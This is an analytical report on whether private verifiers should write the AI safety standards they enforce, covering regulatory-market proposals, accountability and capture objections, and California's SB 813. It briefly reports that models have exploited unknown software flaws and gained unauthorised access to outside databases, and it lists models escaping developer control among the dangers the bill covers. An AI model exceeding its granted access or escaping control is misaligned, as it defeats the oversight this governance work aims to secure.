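# Legitimacy objections to AI safety standards written by private verifiers

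## How a private verifier could come to write the rules it enforces

An AI safety standard is a written set of requirements or tests that an AI system or its developer must meet to pass an assessment. A private verifier is a non-government organisation that carries out the assessment. Legislators, companies and research groups, most of them in the United States, have proposed that private verifiers check the most capable AI systems, and some of the proposals would also let the verifier decide what the standard contains. Critics object that this takes decisions about acceptable danger away from officials the public can remove, and that the resulting rules will tend to suit the industry. Supporters reply that governments lack both the expertise and the speed to write such rules themselves.

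*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes one test from China's standard for generative AI. The developer keeps at least 500 questions that its model ought to refuse and at least 500 that it ought to answer. The model passes if it refuses at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. Whoever chooses the questions, and chooses 95 per cent rather than 99, is the standard author. The standard author need not be the body that runs the test.

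### Frontier developers and the case for outside checks

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that builds the most capable AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, documents that state which dangers the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. A 2025 California law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it.

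*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026), explains that because the companies hold much of the technical expertise, the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. The report adds that some dangers are no longer hypothetical, because since the law passed models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

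Under this approach each developer writes its own standard. Brundage and colleagues doubt that publishing more documents would justify the public's trust, because many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, and because companies in other industries have a poor record of checking themselves. An outside auditor could examine the model, read internal records and interview staff under a duty of confidentiality, then publish a conclusion that others can rely on. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), also expects outsiders to have fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise. But it warns that assessors still struggle to build tests that measure what they want to know, and that experts agree little about which risks matter most.

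An auditor also needs a standard to audit against. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors compare a company's conduct with its own stated policies, the applicable regulations and the industry's best practices. Where regulations are thin and best practice is unsettled, the auditor has to rely on the company's policies or their own judgement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports in its analysis *SB 813* (2026) that Illinois legislators passed a bill in 2026 requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, who must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The committee also quotes trade associations that called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and short of comprehensive standards. If they are right, auditors in Illinois will write much of the standard while they carry out the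 audits.

The newest federal arrangement has the same gap. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, the standards are the companies' own, and the deadline for hiring auditors is a month before the deadline for the standards.

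### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a deliberate way to fill the gap, which they call a regulatory market. They first described it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020).

Hadfield and Clark begin by arguing that legislatures can require AI to be fair or robust but cannot tell engineers what those words require of a working system. Under Canadian toy rules, by contrast, a doll fails if its fabric catches fire within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. They call the lack of comparable rules for AI a technical deficit. Most governments hope that industry standards bodies will fill this gap, but so far these bodies have mainly produced rules about procedure. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, an AI standard from the International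 Organization for Standardization (ISO), asks companies to set their own objectives on matters such as fairness and leaves the technical detail to them.

More detailed standards from the same source would raise the problem Hadfield and Clark call a democratic deficit, because people who are not accountable to voters would be making political trade-offs. The Franklin Institute, a private body, could develop safety standards for steam boilers in 1836 without much loss to democracy, since everybody agreed that riverboat boilers should not explode. But people disagree about how to measure discrimination by an automated system and how much risk to accept for faster innovation.

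The proposal therefore has government set outcomes, either as numbers (a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars) or as principles (public confidence in road safety). Private regulators, which is Hadfield and Clark's name for private verifiers that also write rules, devise the detailed requirements and the technology for checking them. Government licenses only those whose methods reach the outcomes, audits them afterwards, and can suspend or revoke a licence. Each AI company must buy the services of a licensed regulator and may switch to another. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency but are not supposed to compete on how well they protect the public, because every licence holder must meet the government's outcomes.

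Hadfield and Clark apply the idea to biological weapons. Government would announce a date by which frontier developers must hire a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find out what harmful help it can give. A group of experts would license these companies on the general principle that their work should justify high confidence that even state-of-the-art attacks on the model would not make non-state groups better at producing listed toxins. The red-teamers would devise the attacks, and the expert group would judge what "high confidence" means and add detail to the principle over time.

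Officials can check a road safety target by counting accidents, but they cannot count attacks that have not happened. Judging the outcome for biological weapons therefore means judging the tests, and the expert group would have to understand those tests nearly as well as the people who designed them. If it does not, a private company's choice of tests determines how much danger is acceptable, whatever principle the government has announced.

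Hadfield and Clark concede part of this, writing that governments would still need their own technical staff and a budget for oversight. They cite as warnings the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the underfunded federal supervision of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. They add that a market of regulators needs customers, and that competition may fail where only two or three companies build a given type of AI; frontier AI is close to that condition.

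### Ball's private governance

Dean Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that promotes private verification, adapted the idea to frontier AI in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under his proposal, a government commission licenses private bodies, which publish technical standards for safety and security, certify the developers that opt in, and audit them once a year. In return, a certified developer gains a safe harbour from tort liability, the legal responsibility for wrongfully injuring someone, when users cause harm by misusing its models. The developer loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the protection never covers harm from the developer's own use of its models.

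Ball's main argument is that if nothing changes, judges and juries with no particular expertise are likely to set the first substantive safety standards for AI, in whichever cases happen to reach them. Ball also thinks it wrong in principle to hold the maker of a general technology liable for everything its customers do; the victims of a telephone fraud, for example, cannot sue the telephone company.

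That comparison both helps and hurts the argument, as Ball partly admits, because many of the industries with such protection are among the most heavily regulated in America. They are shielded from some lawsuits but subject to public regulation, whereas a certified AI developer would be subject to a private standard instead. Juries don't understand machine learning, but they are public institutions, and the injured person takes part in the trial. Certification happens before the injury, so the injured person has no part in it.

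Ball's scheme also gives government less control over the content of the standards than Hadfield and Clark's does. The commission would judge applicants narrowly on their technical capability and would have no broad power to make rules. The private bodies would interpret "an elevated standard of care" for themselves, with minimal restrictions on their methods, though lawmakers could set numerical targets later, once they had data on real harms. Ball wants the bodies to have this freedom because nobody yet knows the best way to govern AI, and several bodies trying different methods might find it.

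Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* falls between the two designs. Under its proposal, government sets the outcomes after hearing from the public, licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) write the technical criteria and apply them, and companies take part voluntarily.

### The life of a standard

Setting a standard involves several acts, which different people can perform, but all these proposals use the word "standard" as if setting one were a single act.

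The first step is drafting, which largely determines which dangers a standard covers, which tests measure them, and where the threshold lies. The drafters may be the verifier's own staff, a government laboratory, independent outside experts, or a developer whose internal practice becomes the model for its rivals. At ISO, committees of industry experts write the drafts, and most of these experts work for companies that will adopt the standards.

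A governing body then adopts the draft, changes it or sends it back. This is normally the board of directors in a private verifier, the members or their delegates in a standards association, and the appointed commissioners in a public commission. The drafters can tell this body how often a test is likely to miss a dangerous model, but they have no special authority on how many misses the public should accept.

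The board may take public comment before its vote, after it, or not at all. Under notice and comment, the procedure US agencies generally follow, an agency publishes a draft rule, anyone may respond, and the agency must consider and answer the responses. A private body has no such duty unless a statute or its own charter creates one. Hadfield and Clark report that ISO does not open its standards to public review, and Ball's outline does not call for licensed bodies to do so.

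A government can approve a standard's text or the body that writes it. An agency may have the power to refuse the text. Brundage and colleagues, for example, propose that government have final approval over the standards of an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that would hold AI auditors to account. An agency may also endorse a finished private text, as the US aviation regulator did when it accepted a software standard from the private association RTCA as one way of meeting its safety rules. Under a licensing scheme, however, the government approves the body that writes the standards and might never approve the standards themselves.

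Privately written standards are not automatically public. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen ISO standards on AI, under a licence that forbade them to copy or share the texts. AI testers also have a reason to withhold details, because a developer that knows the exact test can prepare its model for it. Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to protect their criteria against such gaming.

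A private verifier, a public inspector, or the developer itself then applies the standard, and applying it always involves adding to it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and criteria instead of confirming the ones a company has picked. Each decision that a piece of evidence is good enough also gives the next assessor a precedent.

Revision comes last, and it matters more for AI than for screw threads. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit finding can go out of date within days or weeks, and Fathom would require IVOs to update their standards and methods regularly. If the updates skip the comment and approval that the original text went through, the reviser can gradually replace a standard the public examined with one it did not. If the updates repeat every step, the speed that made private standards attractive largely disappears.

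### Four arrangements

A private verifier may have a great deal of power over the rules or almost none, depending on who does the drafting at these steps.

| Arrangement | Who decides the content | Who applies it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier writes and applies the standard | The verifier | The same verifier | The proposal by Ball |
| A separate private body writes it | A standards association or industry body | Verifiers with no vote on the text | ISO/IEC 42001 |
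| A private body writes it and government approves it | The private body, subject to a public veto | The private body or other verifiers | The "auditor of auditors" |
| Government writes it and the verifier only applies it | A public agency or commission | Private verifiers | California's SB 813, 2026 text |

Hadfield and Clark's market belongs in the top row with a qualification, because the government sets the outcome that the verifier's detailed rules must achieve. How much this qualification matters depends on how precisely the outcome limits those rules.

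Verifiers called IVOs can differ in who writes their standards. Fathom's IVOs write the criteria they use. Under the 2026 text of SB 813, a bill that Fathom sponsors, a state commission would publish the standards for IVOs. An objection that is fair to one kind of IVO may therefore not apply to the other.

Plans also move between rows as their details are settled. In September 2026 Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed a report that the three companies plan to found a standards body modeled on FINRA, the private regulator of US stockbrokers. If that body left testing to others, it would be a separate private author. But Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, had described talks among the same companies about an industry body to test models before release, and a body that both set standards and tested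 models would be writing and applying its own rules. If Congress gave an agency a veto over the body's standards, as agencies have over those of FINRA and of NERC, its counterpart for the electricity grid, the body would move to another row.

### Label, evidence or condition

Writing a standard gives it no legal force. Its strength depends on what customers, courts and legislatures attach to it.

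The weakest form of private standard is a voluntary label. Companies that pass Fathom's scheme would earn a "gold standard" seal, which other companies could do without and customers could ignore. The seal could still matter. Ball expects frontier developers to depend heavily on reputation when they sell to large firms in regulated industries, and thinks a certificate may matter more to developers than a government fine.

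The standard carries more weight as evidence in court. Someone who sues a developer for negligence has to show that it failed to take reasonable care, and the judge and jury can measure its conduct against a written standard. Either side can use it. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, has noted that information about how companies manage AI can make cases easier to bring and can also help a developer show that its processes were defensible. Legislators can favour the developer with a rebuttable presumption, under which the court assumes that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the claimant proves otherwise. EU law attaches a presumption of this general kind to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request.

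A standard is strongest when a company must pass it to get something it badly wants. In Hadfield and Clark's market, a company within the scheme must submit to a licensed regulator, so the regulator's requirements become a condition of doing business. In Ball's scheme, passing brings immunity from misuse claims. Ball also allows for a mix of protections, such as full immunity for incidents below $500 million in property damage and only a presumption of reasonable care above that.

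A label mostly affects companies that want it and customers who rely on it, while immunity affects people who never chose the verifier and may not know it exists. If a fraudster uses a certified model to rob someone, then unless the developer was at least grossly negligent, the victim loses the claim against it because of a standard the verifier wrote. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. That warning applies most to Ball's proposal, because the same body writes the standard and issues the certificate that stops the lawsuit.

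## The two charges: no democratic accountability, and rules that suit the industry

A fraud victim who loses a claim because the developer met a private standard could complain that nobody answerable to the public decided the standard was good enough to stop a lawsuit. The victim could also complain that the standard was weak because developers paid the body that wrote it. Critics tend to make both complaints at once. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), which analyzes that year's text of the bill, quotes civil-society groups who objected to the bill's plan to "privatize government regulatory authority". The committee itself warns that private verifiers competing for clients would have a reason to lower their standards.

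The accountability charge is that private verifiers write standards without democratic accountability. The capture charge is that their standards suit the industry, because a captured rule-making body serves the industry it governs rather than the public. A safeguard may answer one charge but not the other. If a verifier lived off an endowment and took no industry money, it could write a very strict standard, and someone harmed by an AI system could still ask who gave it the right. A legislature could also approve a weak standard after a season of lobbying, which would make elected officials responsible for the standard without making it any stronger.

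### The accountability charge

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. A standard has public force when passing it changes the legal position of outsiders, for instance by stopping an injured person from suing.
2. The content of a safety standard includes choices about how much danger to accept and who should bear it, and facts alone do not settle those choices.
3. People who live under such choices should be able to question whoever makes them and, through elections or through the officials they elect, remove them.
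4. They cannot do this to the board of a private verifier.

If all four claims hold, a private verifier should not have the last word on a standard with public force.

The accountability charge barely applies to a voluntary label, which has little public force. The right to question and remove decision-makers is harder to dispute. In *The Private Role in Public Governance*, the legal scholar Jody Freeman (2000) describes it as the basic notion behind American government, that citizens should be able to punish or reward decision-makers by voting them in or out. Galperin (2024), writing about private environmental rules, adds that private schemes often lack democratic practices and can also weaken public control over the decisions they take over. On that view, the harm goes beyond one unaccountable text, because a legislature that has handed AI safety to licensed verifiers has less reason to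 debate it in public.

The remaining claim is that a safety standard contains choices that facts do not settle. Anyone who calls such a standard purely technical denies this, and the quickest way to test whether they are right is with numbers.

### What experts can and cannot settle

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose five frontier developers operate for ten years, and a standard allows each of them a certain yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, meaning here an event that kills 10,000 people. A strict version of the standard allows a chance of 1 in 10,000 per developer per year. A loose version allows 1 in 1,000. Five developers over ten years make 50 developer-years. If the chances are independent and each developer uses up its whole allowance, the probability of at least one catastrophe in the decade is:

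- strict version: 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^50, or about 0.5 per cent
- loose version: 1 − (1 − 0.001)^50, or about 4.9 per cent

That is roughly 1 in 200 against 1 in 20.

Engineers and biologists can try to estimate the yearly chance for a given model, state how uncertain the estimate is, and work out which precautions would lower the chance. But their technical skill can't determine whether a chance of 1 in 20 is too high.

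Counting the benefits of the loose version still leaves an ethical choice. The loose version is expected to cause 500 deaths (50 developer-years × 0.001 × 10,000 deaths), against 50 for the strict version. Suppose the loose version also lets useful models out sooner, and the medical research they speed up saves exactly 450 people. The two versions are then equal on a plain count of lives. A reasonable person could still prefer the strict one, because a single disaster seems worse than the same number of scattered deaths, or because the patients who gain and the people who die would be different people. Deciding by the plain count is also an ethical position.

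Other industries set explicit numerical limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the British rule for nuclear plants, under which a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". A verifier could borrow these limits for AI, but British officials chose them for nuclear power. By borrowing them, the verifier would be judging that the public should tolerate as much danger from an AI company as from a nuclear plant.

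Frontier developers mostly avoid stating a probability of disaster. As a proxy for risk, they use capability thresholds, which are levels of performance at which a company must add safeguards. Many also count only marginal risk, the danger a model adds to some baseline, and *Open Problems* notes that they choose different baselines. The choice matters a lot because if every developer compares its model with those its rivals already sell, each can report that it adds almost no danger while the total danger stays high. A standard that states no probability still permits whatever chance of disaster remains in the models that pass.

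So any safety standard with a pass mark contains value judgements, although some parts involve far less judgement than others. How to store test results securely, for example, is mostly a question for specialists.

### The capture charge

Evidence can support or refute the capture charge, which is a prediction about how a verifier will behave, but it cannot refute the accountability charge, which is a claim about who has the right to decide.

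Critics predict that private verifiers will write rules that suit the industry, because developers pay for their own certification and want to pass. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a test for, say, help with biological weapons is thorough or superficial, so a verifier that relaxes the test pleases its clients and faces no visible consequences until something goes wrong. Nobody has to be corrupt for this to happen. Staff who move between verifiers and developers will come to share a view of what is feasible to require. Competition between verifiers can add to the pressure, but a monopoly would face it too, because there are so few frontier AI developers to certify. A verifier with five equal clients loses a fifth of its income when one leaves.

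Freeman's account of American standards bodies gives the prediction some support. In the 1960s and early 1970s, these bodies did not guarantee balanced committees or a fair hearing for interested parties, and larger firms had disproportionate influence, which often secured favourable treatment for their products. Federal agencies meanwhile adopted many of the resulting standards as law.

Private rules for steam boilers, which Hadfield and Clark thought did democracy little harm, still produced a scandal. In 1982 the US Supreme Court upheld an antitrust ruling against the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which writes the boiler code. Volunteers on its code committee, including an executive of the leading maker of a boiler safety device, had helped produce an interpretation of the code that made a rival's device look unsafe. Agreement about the goal weakens the accountability charge,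 but it did not stop a company from using the code against a rival.

The boiler case also shows that rules which suit an industry, or its leading firms, can be strict. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) describes a Japanese safety standard for skis from 1986. The country's young ski industry asked for it, no foreign maker's skis met it, and the official reason was that Japanese snow was different. Large AI developers could likewise favour tests so expensive that only they could afford them. A strict standard is therefore weak evidence that its author is independent of the industry.

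Büthe and Mattli's larger study, *The New Global Rulers*, examines who wins inside three of the most important private standards bodies: the International Accounting Standards Board, ISO, and ISO's electrical counterpart, the IEC. They summarise the findings in The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), reporting that they drew on surveys of more than 2,000 firms and over 200 interviews. They conclude that rule-making in these bodies is political, though the participants conduct the politics in technical language. Influence went to those who learned about the agenda early and presented a united position. American interests tended to prevail in accounting standards and European interests in product standards, because each had national institutions well fitted to the international body in that field.

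This evidence concerns competition between firms, so it does not show that private standards harm the public. It does show that early information and a common position help firms win, and a handful of frontier developers have both advantages. They know which tests are coming because they help to invent them, and they can agree on a position in one meeting. Consumer groups, and people in countries where the models are sold but not developed, would hear about the tests late and take many different positions. Büthe and Mattli note that non-commercial interests tend to be under-represented in standards bodies even where the process is open to them in principle.

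Verifiers do have a reason to be strict, because a certificate known to be worthless won't persuade anyone, including the corporate customers Ball has in mind. This check works when the buyer of the AI system is the one relying on the certificate. It works much less well when the certificate brings legal immunity, because a court has to honour it even if the verifier has a poor reputation.

### Three grounds for accepting a rule

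Political scientists distinguish several reasons people might have to accept a rule they dislike. Fritz Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, takes two of them from Abraham Lincoln's "government by the people" and "government for the people". A rule has input legitimacy if it comes from the preferences of those it governs, through elections or some other real say. It has output legitimacy if it serves their common interest by solving problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot solve. Vivien Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether decision-makers work efficiently, can be held responsible, give citizens access to information and listen to organised groups as they turn demands into results.

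An AI safety standard would have input legitimacy if the people exposed to the danger, or representatives they chose, had a say in whether 1 in 20 was acceptable. It would have throughput legitimacy if its writers published drafts, gave reasons for rejecting objections, and declared conflicts of interest. It would have output legitimacy if it kept disasters rare at a tolerable cost. The accountability charge is mainly about input. Critics who make the capture charge say the process is corrupted and expect poor output as a result.

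Schmidt thinks that improving one of the three can strengthen the others, but process has limits. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, gives the example of Meta's Oversight Board, a chartered panel that reviews the company's decisions to remove posts and publishes reasoned opinions. Abiri argues that such a panel can make Meta's moderation of speech less arbitrary but cannot justify Meta having so much power over speech. A verifier with exemplary consultation might be in the same position, though it would have the advantage of being licensed by a legislature. How much that helps depends on how much the legislature decided for itself before leaving the rest to the verifier.

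*Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes*, by the legal scholar Julia Black (2008), treats legitimacy as something regulators work to obtain. Private regulators need it badly because they often cannot use the law to make anyone comply. But they can choose whose approval to seek, and may adapt to the audiences that will support them while neglecting the rest. Praise for a verifier from developers and insurers is therefore weak evidence that the public has reason to accept its standards.

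People may accept a body in one role and reject it in another. Black's example is ICANN, the private organisation that manages internet domain names. One scholar considers it legitimate for technical coordination but not for broader policy, because its decisions are closed and few people take part. The public might likewise accept a verifier as a tester but not as the author of the standard.

Separating the author of a standard from its verifier is an obvious remedy for capture, but it can leave an injured person less sure whom to hold responsible. Black discusses this as the problem of "many hands". It is hard to blame a rule's author for how someone else enforced it, or the enforcer for a rule it did not write. A verifier that both writes and applies its standard cannot shift the blame in this way.

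### Self-regulation, agencies and expertise

Supporters of private verifiers can answer that critics are comparing verifiers with an ideal legislature, when frontier developers currently write the standards themselves. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to incorporating national and international standards, according to a bill digest published by CalMatters, but a developer's framework can still be weak on the most important point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 4 per cent for setting a risk tolerance. The framework ruled out certain risks of "severe harm" without defining the phrase, and its criteria for an acceptable level of risk were vague and left to the company's discretion.

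Standards written by an outside verifier would probably be more legitimate than those AI companies write for themselves. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) offers a four-grade scale for judging AI governance. An arrangement fails on legitimacy when private actors exercise quasi-governmental authority with no democratic authorisation and no accountability to the people affected. The next grade up, "strained", covers delegation to non-democratic actors. Frameworks that companies write for themselves come close to failing, while a verifier operating under a statute would more likely count as strained.

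This is a good argument for a verifier whose certificate serves as a label. It is much weaker when the certificate protects the company from lawsuits, because the verifier then replaces a jury as well as the company's own framework.

Another reply is that government agencies, such as nuclear regulators, are unelected too. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni, in *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU*, credit Scharpf with the point that every advanced democracy delegates widely, to constitutional courts, central banks, prosecutors and technical administrators. Freeman goes further and shows that American agencies routinely issue rules that private bodies drafted, sometimes after only a cursory round of comment. The law directed the US workplace safety agency, in its early years, to adopt existing consensus standards unless they would not improve safety or health.

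The reply shows that a rule-maker need not be elected, but not that it can do without control. Congress can question an agency's head and cut its budget, the executive can demand a cost-benefit analysis of its major rules, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored the evidence. These controls are indirect and often weak. Black observes in *Calling Regulators to Account* that an agency's independence and its political accountability are in tension, which blurs who is responsible for what. Still, agencies are subject to these controls by default, whereas a private verifier is subject to them only if a statute or contract imposes them. US courts draw a similar line in the private nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional principle that government may not give regulatory power to a private body without keeping real control over it.

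Freeman concludes that accountability can come from several sources at once, including professional norms, contracts, independent third parties and the regulated firms themselves. She calls the total "aggregate accountability". She also thinks it naive to treat an agency's adoption of a private text as enough evidence that someone is accountable for it. Her approach gives supporters of private verifiers their best answer to the accountability charge, but to use it they have to list the controls and show that each one works. Several of these controls come from the industry, so an arrangement that relied mostly on those would revive the capture charge.

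The most practical reply is that government lacks the needed expertise and speed. The office of Senator McNerney, who authored SB 813, says independent experts and academics can adapt standards to changing technology more nimbly than the state legislature can. Büthe and Mattli give a similar reason for the growth of private rule-making worldwide, and Freeman agrees that agencies know too little about industrial practice to manage alone.

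With the invented figures, this reply gives a strong reason to let experts estimate the yearly chance of catastrophe and design the tests, but no reason to let them decide whether the acceptable chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. Tests may go out of date within weeks, but the level of danger the public will accept could stay fixed for years, so an elected body could set it without slowing anything down. *Open Problems* mentions another possibility, that panels drawn from several groups in society should inform the choice.

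The division is less clean in practice, because a stale test can turn a strict limit into a loose one without anybody changing the number. As with Hadfield and Clark's expert group, officials would have to understand the tests to notice, so public control needs public expertise. Whether government has that expertise is partly a political decision. Amendments on 24 August 2026 removed the state commission and state-written standards planned in SB 813, and with them a chance for government to gain the expertise it supposedly lacks. BSA, a software trade association, welcomed the change, and CIO Dive reports that the governor signed the bill in September.

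### Can good results justify a private author?

The remaining reply relies on output legitimacy, the idea that who wrote a private standard may not matter if it keeps people safe. Elected lawmakers do not always write effective rules. For example, New York City's 2021 law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology thinks its scope is too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

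In *Die Euro-Rettung als Demokratieproblem*, an essay on the rescue of the euro, Scharpf (2013) writes that he would now rank output legitimacy above input legitimacy, because the power to coerce people is justified only if it serves their general interest and treats them justly. But he adds that the most important safeguard of output legitimacy in a representative democracy is the election, which can end a failing government's mandate. On his account, good results are hard to separate from the power to remove whoever produces bad ones.

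Revoking a verifier's licence could stand in for the election if officials could tell when the results were bad, but for catastrophes they mostly could not. In the invented example, five developers would get through ten years without a catastrophe 99.5 per cent of the time under the strict standard and 95.1 per cent of the time under the loose one. Officials would therefore learn almost nothing from such a decade about which standard they had. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a developer's yearly chance of a catastrophe was below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 developer-years without one, or 600 years for the five developers.

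The reply is stronger for common harms. Officials can count frauds and break-ins that involve certified models, compare verifiers, and drop those with bad records. But they would need honest incident reports, and much of that information would come from the developers and verifiers themselves. The same problem applies to near misses, the obvious substitute when disasters are too rare to count. If the verifier writes the standard, it would also decide what counts as a near miss.

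## Who would write the standards under California's SB 813 and other US bills

California legislators changed their minds several times about who should write AI safety standards. SB 813 began as a bill on how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. In March 2025 its author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced that text with a scheme for private verifiers of AI. The bill went through eight amended versions before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. The main versions differ in who would write the standard, what power the state would have over its text, and how much an audit or certificate would help a developer in court.

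| Version | Who writes the standard | What the state could do | Effect in an injury lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | The private verifier (MRO) | Accept or reject the MRO's plan, but not change it | Certification is a defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| After the April 2025 hearing | The MRO | The same, and set minimum requirements for every plan | The court presumes that a certified developer took reasonable care |
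| 5 January 2026 | The private verifier (IVO) | Accept or reject the IVO's plan, but not change it; set minimum requirements | None |
| June and July 2026 | A state commission | Write the text | None in June; from July an audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| 24 August 2026 and the signed law | Each IVO, for the methods it uses | Choose which verifiers to designate | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

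### The 2025 texts

In 2025, SB 813 called private verifiers multistakeholder regulatory organisations, or MROs. An applicant would send the state Attorney General a plan. According to the bill texts published by CalMatters, the plan had to cover how the applicant would audit developers and deal with certain dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and models that escape their developer's control. The Attorney General would consider the applicant's staff, methods, independence from the AI industry and plans for developing "measurable standards", then decide whether the plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", a phrase the bill did not define. The Attorney General could reject a plan but not modify it. A successful applicant would certify developers for three years before it had to reapply, and would withdraw certificates from models that fell short of its own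 requirements.

A certificate gave the developer an affirmative defence, so it could defeat an injured person's claim even if it had been careless. The defence excluded only intentional misconduct. The Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. The only consequence the bill provided for was that the MRO that had certified the software might lose its designation.

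In the press release *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, Senator Jerry McNerney's office described the MROs as nonprofit panels of experts and academics whose standards would be public. The bill itself did not require MROs to be nonprofits or to publish their standards. The release also carried endorsements from Gillian Hadfield and Dean Ball, whose own proposals for private regulation resembled the bill. Hadfield praised its mix of private expertise and public oversight. Ball said that asking today's policymakers to devise rules for advanced AI was like asking the ancient Greeks to write a Beethoven piano sonata.

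A group of academics and civil-society experts argued to the committee that nobody can forecast what AI will be able to do or when, so a traditional agency will struggle to regulate it. They said independent experts could devise strong standards "while still being accountable to government leaders". The March text provided little of that accountability. The Attorney General could revoke a designation on five grounds, including that a certified model had caused "significant harm", but the committee found no provision for how the Attorney General would monitor any of them, apart from reading the MRO's own reports.

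The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, had a good answer to the argument from speed. Courts already consider whether a company followed sensible industry standards. A developer could point to a good MRO standard in court, but a victim should not lose a claim because the MRO wrote a poor one. On this view, experts can write and revise standards as quickly as they like without anyone needing immunity.

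The coalition that accused the bill of privatising regulatory authority consisted of the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and TechEquity. Much of its complaint was that legislators had not said what made a risk acceptable or an MRO independent. It wanted "much more clear and enforceable definitions" before they delegated such decisions to private bodies. It also read the bill as requiring the Attorney General to designate at least one MRO even if no applicant was good enough, and as preventing the revocation of an MRO's designation if the MRO had misled the state but not "materially". Legislators could have fixed these faults by writing more of the rules themselves, but the coalition would have preferred them to regulate AI like other dangerous products.

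The coalition also doubted that any organisation in the United States could qualify as an MRO except, perhaps, the bill's sponsor, Fathom. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that proposes a bill and campaigns for it. Fathom told the committee that only a handful of organisations were likely to qualify and that it was one of them.

Fathom's interest does not show that it would have written weak standards, and the shortage of expertise may well be real. But Hadfield and Clark rely on competition between private regulators, and a shortage that left only two or three MROs would allow little of it. An Attorney General with only one MRO would also hesitate to revoke its designation, because that would end the scheme.

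Industry also opposed the bill, for nearly the opposite reason. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to "the exclusion of industry participation in MROs". TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, feared that standards written without industry would be too academic and neglect companies' internal testing. It wanted California to build on established bodies such as ISO, which would have given companies more influence because industry experts write ISO's drafts. These objections count against the simplest version of the capture charge, since the companies' lobbyists evidently did not regard the MROs as their own.

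McNerney agreed to amendments at the April 2025 hearing. The defence became a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, and it no longer protected companies that merely used the model. The Attorney General would write regulations, with stakeholder input, on the minimum contents of a plan and on conflicts of interest. MROs would still write the standards, and the state could not change what they wrote under each heading.

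### A state commission, then a state standard

The January 2026 text replaced the Attorney General with a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission, renamed the verifiers IVOs, and dropped the presumption in court. It also made explicit that the verifiers would choose the level of risk. For each danger it planned to check, an IVO had to submit "a proposed definition of acceptable levels of risk", with target levels and ways to measure the risk. The commission could reject the plan but, like the Attorney General in the earlier text, could not modify it.

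In the previous section's invented example, an IVO would therefore have proposed the limit on a developer's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, such as 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. Unless the commission used its power over minimum requirements to set a common limit, two IVOs could have won approval with different limits, and developers could have chosen the IVO with the looser one. Hadfield and Clark's design would have left the limit to government.

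The Senate floor analysis, which staff prepare for senators before a vote, stated that the bill let an IVO adopt regulations, but the bill's text gave that power to the commission. The Senate passed the bill 31 to 7.

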